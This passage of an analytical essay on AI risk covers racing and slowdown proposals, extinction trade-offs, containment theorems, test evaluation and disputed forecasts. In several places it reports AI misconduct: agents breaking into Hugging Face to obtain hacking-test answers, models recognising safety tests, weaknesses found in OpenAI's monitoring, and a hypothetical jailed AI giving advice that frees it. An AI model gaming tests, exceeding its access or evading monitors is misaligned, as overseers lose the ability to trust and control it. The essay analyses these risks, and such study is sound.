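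This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, since the petitions, resignations and bills of summer 2026 show that people do react. But it offers less reassurance about the outcome. Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, which could end badly in other ways. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold, so it might fail if it comes after machines have taken over most work. The danger is greatest if each step is too convenient to provoke resistance until people have lost the means to resist successfully. None of this requires superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, only AI that is cheaper than people at most of the work that gives them influence.

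### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Companies that consider all this dangerous might still carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might each gain 7 if both went slowly and 3 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 10 and the other would get nothing. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, since it gets 10 instead of 7 if the other goes slowly, and 3 instead of nothing if the other races. They therefore both race and get 3, although both would have preferred 7.

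On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced models published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to use them.

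On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how far a group of them would go to achieve a score. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

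The evaluators matter because a company will not slow down unless it can check that its rivals are slowing down too. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, reports that Altman promises to admit them too, that Elon Musk agrees with Amodei, and that Demis Hassabis approves of the direction but says the details need work. State lawmakers had already called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). National governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

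Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Competitors who agree to produce less, or more slowly, may be breaking it, and an agreement that protects the public from a dangerous product may look much like one that protects companies from competition. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for government waivers that would let American companies coordinate on safety. Altman answered that the work need not wait for an exemption, in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

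On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average error on text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the next word about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is objective and hard to inflate, but it captures little of what a model can do with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance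 and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Two companies have already slowed development a little unilaterally. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so the decision evidently didn't put investors off.

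The claim that no company will slow down alone is therefore too strong. A company can give up some of its lead, but probably not all of it. Companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei reports that those employers usually then took more interest in the practice. Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, which is the competition argument applied to countries.

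### Whether a slowdown could prevent an explosion

Smith thinks slowing AI progress would achieve little if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace might postpone the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but AI would still reach the threshold. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it merely ensures someone else gets it first. He also doesn't expect safety research to make good use of the extra time, because an explosion would immediately outpace it and the superintelligence would decide its own values.

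Amodei had already argued that even a short delay could be valuable. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from models that weak. They can now study deception and loss of control in systems that show them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose researchers have a 15% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI. With two years they have a 28% chance, and with four years a 48% chance. On those figures, Smith's postponement from 2028 to 2030 would be very valuable.

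The calculation assumes that a method found in time would still work on a superintelligence, and Smith denies that it would. But a system that chose its own values would start from the values people had trained into it. If Häggström is right that an AI would usually judge a new goal by its current one, work done before the intelligence explosion would matter more than anything done afterwards.

A slowdown could also target the feedback loop rather than progress in general. Amodei's principles for legislation, proposed in November, include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the models of self-improvement described earlier, progress runs away only if the loop is strong enough, so a rule that kept people or scarce compute in the loop might prevent an explosion for as long as everyone obeyed it. Smith and Vinge would question how long everyone would obey. The AI Futures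 Project accepts that nobody can prevent superintelligence for ever, but proposes delaying it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI can speed up medical progress, some people will die because AI was slowed down.

### How much risk of extinction growth is worth

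Economists long left this trade-off to others. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still called the singularity and existential risk science fiction, but urged economists to study them. Growiec and Prettner have since compared scenarios in which AI takes over the main economic decisions. In the best, which they call cornucopia, the AI's goals match human flourishing and a fully automated economy grows as fast as its hardware does. In the others, its goals don't match, and humanity dies out either right after the takeover or later, because of a chance event or a new ability the AI has gained.

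They ask what a benevolent planner would choose on behalf of everyone. Let *u*₀ be the value of the future without such AI and *u*₁ its value in cornucopia, and count extinction as zero. If the probability of extinction is *p*, building the AI is worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*)*u*₁ > *u*₀, or *p* < 1 − *u*₀/*u*₁.

The acceptable risk depends on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already fairly well off. If the best possible life scores 100 and the future without AI scores 80, the planner should accept a risk of up to 20%. If the future without AI scores 95, the limit is 5%. But if more wealth keeps adding value without limit, enough growth could justify almost any gamble.

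Growiec and Prettner think that the value of wealth levels off. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner in their model would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to build the AI if some risk remained. Even a planner who valued wealth without limit would pay a large amount for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety.

Like the precautionary argument, the conclusion about spending holds only if the money would lower the risk. The comparison still shows that huge economic benefits don't automatically outweigh a small chance of losing everything. It also shows how competition distorts the decision, because the planner counts the whole loss, while a company's owners receive much of the gain from winning and bear only a small part of the harm to everyone else.

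### If the singularity does not come

Companies are also spending money that they may never earn back unless AI transforms the economy. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Assuming that the firms know what they are doing, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the planned investment makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold.

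If the equipment bought for $760 billion in 2026 lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, that year's purchases alone have to bring in about $228 billion a year: $152 billion to replace the equipment and $76 billion for the investors. AI could be extremely useful without producing such profits. If several companies offer similar models, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices. Fear of losing a race can also lead each company to invest more than its own likely sales would justify.

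Although the building of data centres is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, Furman estimated in November 2026 that it had so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, he put the gain at about 0.6%. If investment returned to its old level and shares lost their gains, the direct loss would be about that size, which is unpleasant but smaller than the loss in a typical recession. Unpaid debts could make it considerably worse.

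## Epistemic arguments about risk and what they require

The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model knows how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, but real governments don't. Several arguments about risk start from that ignorance. Some concern what people may never be able to know about a superintelligence, while others concern what people could find out but haven't, because a company keeps the evidence secret or nobody has a reliable test.

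### Moves and outcomes

Vinge's opaque wall across the future is often explained by saying that people can no more understand a superintelligence than an ant can understand a city. In a mailing-list debate with Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people fairly well for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches live off humans without knowing what humans think about. People might likewise predict some simple things about a superintelligence.

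In his reply, Vinge made a weaker claim than his image of a wall across the future had suggested. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The economist Robin Hanson complained that this added little to the idea that superhumans would bring big changes. His complaint is fair, but Vinge's claim still matters for risk because, if true, plans based on past experience would become less reliable.

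Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) to separate two kinds of prediction. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play those moves and would be just as strong, so a weaker player can't predict them. But the weaker player can predict the result. In the chess rating system, a player with a lead of *d* points should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. The best programs lead the best humans by roughly 800 points, which gives an expected score of 99%.

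This prediction works because everybody knows that the program is trying to win, and because nothing off the board matters. Neither is true of AI in general. In July 2026, OpenAI knew that its models were trying to get a high score on a hacking test, but it did not foresee that they would break into Hugging Face to find the answers. A prediction that the models would find a way to score well would have been correct, but it would have left out the break-in, which was what people cared about.

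Unpredictability alone doesn't imply danger. If nothing could be predicted about the world after a singularity, nobody would have grounds for predicting either extinction or abundance. The argument for caution needs another premise, such as that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so a powerful agent indifferent to those conditions would probably change them for the worse. That premise depends on the agent's goals and abilities, so the argument again relies on orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

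### Whether anyone would notice

Bostrom's comparison with a traveller falling into a black hole raises a different problem. People might not notice when they pass the point at which they can no longer stop AI progress. Vinge expected the event that set off the runaway to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". In 1998 he grouped a singularity that never happens with one that is "not recognizable".

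People disagree about the singularity partly because they use the word for different events, and more data would not settle that part of the dispute. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 debate, thought the singularity might already have happened, because companies produce things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747. Altman told an interviewer that he and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it, according to Fortune (2026), and he now places himself inside the singularity. Riemer and Peter reply in their University of Sydney article that people still start every training or engineering loop in which AI improves AI.

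Good's feedback loop, by contrast, should produce observable signs, such as a rising share of research done by AI and shorter gaps between generations. But Bostrom's worry has some support, because in the simple model of self-improvement the first year of a runaway looks much like the first year of a slowdown.

### What no program can decide about all programs

Another argument uses Turing's 1936 theorem about the halting problem, which shows that no program can always determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. D would then do the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

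In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs the number 7". By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. For any program P and any input, one can write a new program that runs P on that input in isolation and does something harmful if P ever stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so a perfect harm detector could solve the halting problem. No general procedure can therefore decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm, and Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that such a check could not guarantee that a superintelligence would be contained.

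The proof is sound, but developers don't have to run arbitrary programs. A program that prints the date and stops is easy to prove harmless. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a cautious developer can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. In 2009 an Australian team went much further and completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The theorem also covers accounting software, but few people would conclude that such software is uncontrollable.

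The main obstacle to checking a neural network is the number of possible cases, not undecidability. One pass through a network takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it always stops, and developers can limit how many times an agent's loop repeats. In principle they could check every case, but there are far too many. In one common design, each unit either passes on its signal or outputs zero, so *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity.

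In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One property was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns, but the method could rule out huge numbers of them at once. A large language model has vastly more units and accepts almost any text as input.

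Even with faster checking, developers would still have to decide what to prove. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express in numbers, but nobody has a formula for harm, and whether an answer does harm can depend on what the reader does with it. seL4's developers also wrote it so that they could prove things about it, whereas training only produces weights that score well. A learned model is therefore closer than an operating system to the arbitrary program in the theorem. For now, developers have to rely mostly on tests and monitoring.

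### Evidence that the public cannot check

In November 2026 METR reported that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of whether they behave as intended from tests of their abilities, often because something in the test looks fake. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test passes 95% of the safe models but only 10% of the dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test and 60% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to between 6 and 7%. The test still provides some evidence, but if a company reports only the pass, the public can't tell which case applies.

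Companies also monitor their agents during real work, which avoids artificial tests but still leaves gaps. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to an October entry in METR's *Updates*.

Outsiders know even less about how fast AI is improving AI. According to extracts in thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the company's acceleration. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on the redacted evidence.

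In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said they were justified because the evidence was commercially sensitive and because describing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but it also means that the case for hiding evidence of a feedback loop gets stronger as the evidence improves.

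The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal. Even someone who is certain that METR is honest can't find out whether another careful reader would have reached a different conclusion.

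Anthropic's risk report from August shows how much a short public statement can leave out. The public version put the research speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor as low as 1.3.

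Elected bodies are now seeking more access to the evidence. Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but that a committee can still examine it. If the committee got confidential access, ordinary readers would still have to trust someone, but they could compare the judgements of two bodies that had seen the same material.

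### What the forecasting record supports

People who can't examine the evidence may turn to expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

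This is mild support, since "about even" counts towards the majority. The survey is also three years old, and its other answers depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116, although the two events should come at about the same time. A survey a year earlier had put the first date at 2060 instead of 2047. Forecasts that vary this much are a poor guide to the exact odds of an intelligence explosion.

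The record of past forecasts is more informative. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

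These misses are a good reason to expect faster progress than most people predict, but they are much weaker evidence for a runaway. If a forecaster expects AI to gain 8 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index and it gains 14, the forecast is 9 points too low after 18 months and 18 points too low after three years. The error keeps growing even though progress is linear. Test scores can also exaggerate a surprise, because if many of the problems are about equally hard, a model that becomes able to solve one soon solves most of them. The forecast errors are also correlated, since revenue and test scores both depend on how good the models are, so dozens of misses may amount to one large surprise.

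Forecasts of the pace of research bear more directly on a singularity, and some of these were too low as well. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR explains that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute had made one seem unlikely. If METR's estimate of a doubling is right, these well-informed people underestimated the feedback and should raise their estimates of it. However, the pace can double without the feedback loop ever running away.

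Forecasts of the singularity itself have a worse record, and they have erred in the opposite direction. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. *Making AI Inevitable* describes an earlier forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Todd's scores therefore support taking forecasts of capability more seriously than before, but, like Adams's coal figures, they give no reason to think that progress will keep accelerating.

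### Why informed people disagree

People with access to the same public evidence still reach opposite conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They split each argument into premises and classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers. The two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% of the pairs on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships.

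People disagreed about existential risk mainly because they made different forecasts and claims about causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. LeCun expected countermeasures to keep up, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks another AI's attempts at manipulation. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a century or more. They disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

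The study covers the guests of one podcast, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. Still, the finding is encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than it can change values.

*Making AI Inevitable* is less hopeful. It traces the disagreement over whether AI will transform society to philosophical views about history and technological change, such as whether progress tends to continue or level off. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed".

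Both accounts can be partly right. Whether compute will hold back automated researchers is a question about causes, but until someone runs the experiment, people answer it by thinking of other technologies. Measurements change minds, as when the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward after METR's report. Argument alone seems to change fewer. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts talked for months and hardly converged.

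### Relying on conclusions that nobody can check

People could also ask AI systems to judge the evidence for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "epistemic disruption" among the grand challenges of an intelligence explosion, along with AI takeover. The seriousness of the problem depends on whether people can check answers they couldn't produce themselves.

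Mathematics is the most favourable case. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, because a much smaller program checks every step. People do have to trust that program and check that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis. A confused or dishonest AI could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. Mathematicians might still not understand why the theorem is true, which is a loss to mathematics but does not endanger anyone who relies on the result.

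Automatic tests are a weaker check on software. The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed them. No program can check the answers to many other questions, such as what caused a war or whether a welfare reform will work. People can check a sample of an AI's answers by hand, but if 2% of the answers are wrong, a person who checks 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding no mistake (0.98⁵⁰). That calculation assumes the person would recognise a mistake, which becomes less likely as the questions get harder.

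Dependence can be rational. Most people can't check their doctor's reasoning, but they trust it because doctors have track records, colleagues who may disagree, and legal duties. AI systems could earn trust in a similar way, but independent second opinions are harder to get. Two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and so may models from different companies that learned from similar data. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, compares relying on such similar systems to planting a single crop, which does well in the conditions it was bred for but can fail everywhere at once in others.

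Hassani is mainly concerned about people who believe in the singularity too early. They may hand important decisions to AI as if it already had comprehensive intelligence, when it is still brittle and depends on the assumptions in its training. This harm would be greatest if no singularity were near, because the systems would then be least trustworthy.

Slow harm could be hard to detect. Bostrom told Gulan Media (2026) that if social media were nudging public debate towards some "insane or violent" state, people might not clearly notice until the process was far advanced. He was talking about existing information systems and did not say this was likely. The same could happen with AI advisers, because people who form their opinions with an adviser's help are less able to judge that adviser independently.

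Dependence would be most dangerous in AI safety research. According to Patel, Paul Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have very little time to decide whether to trust an AI's method for making AI trustworthy. Vinge described an extreme case in which jailers hold a mind that thinks a million times faster than they do. He thought that over some years of its own time, it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. A checker for safety claims, like the one for proofs, would make such advice much less dangerous, but nobody has built one.

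### Which arguments need superintelligence

The strong form of Vinge's argument requires superintelligence, or at least a system far better than people at whatever it is doing. Complete dependence, in which neither people nor any tool they trust could assess an AI's advice, requires the same. An intelligence explosion would make both problems worse by giving people less time to learn from mistakes. Bostrom's scenario, in which a feedback loop crosses the threshold for a runaway unnoticed, requires a loop already close to that threshold, but the AI in the loop could still be worse than people at most things.

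The remaining arguments apply to systems in use now. The theorem about harm applies to every general-purpose computer and would still apply if AI stopped improving. Nobody can verify the weights of current models, and these models can already detect some tests. Whether or not Anthropic's acceleration ever becomes a runaway, only a few people outside the company have seen the best evidence on it. A doctor or judge who accepts an AI's conclusion without being able to check it is already taking the risk that Hassani describes.
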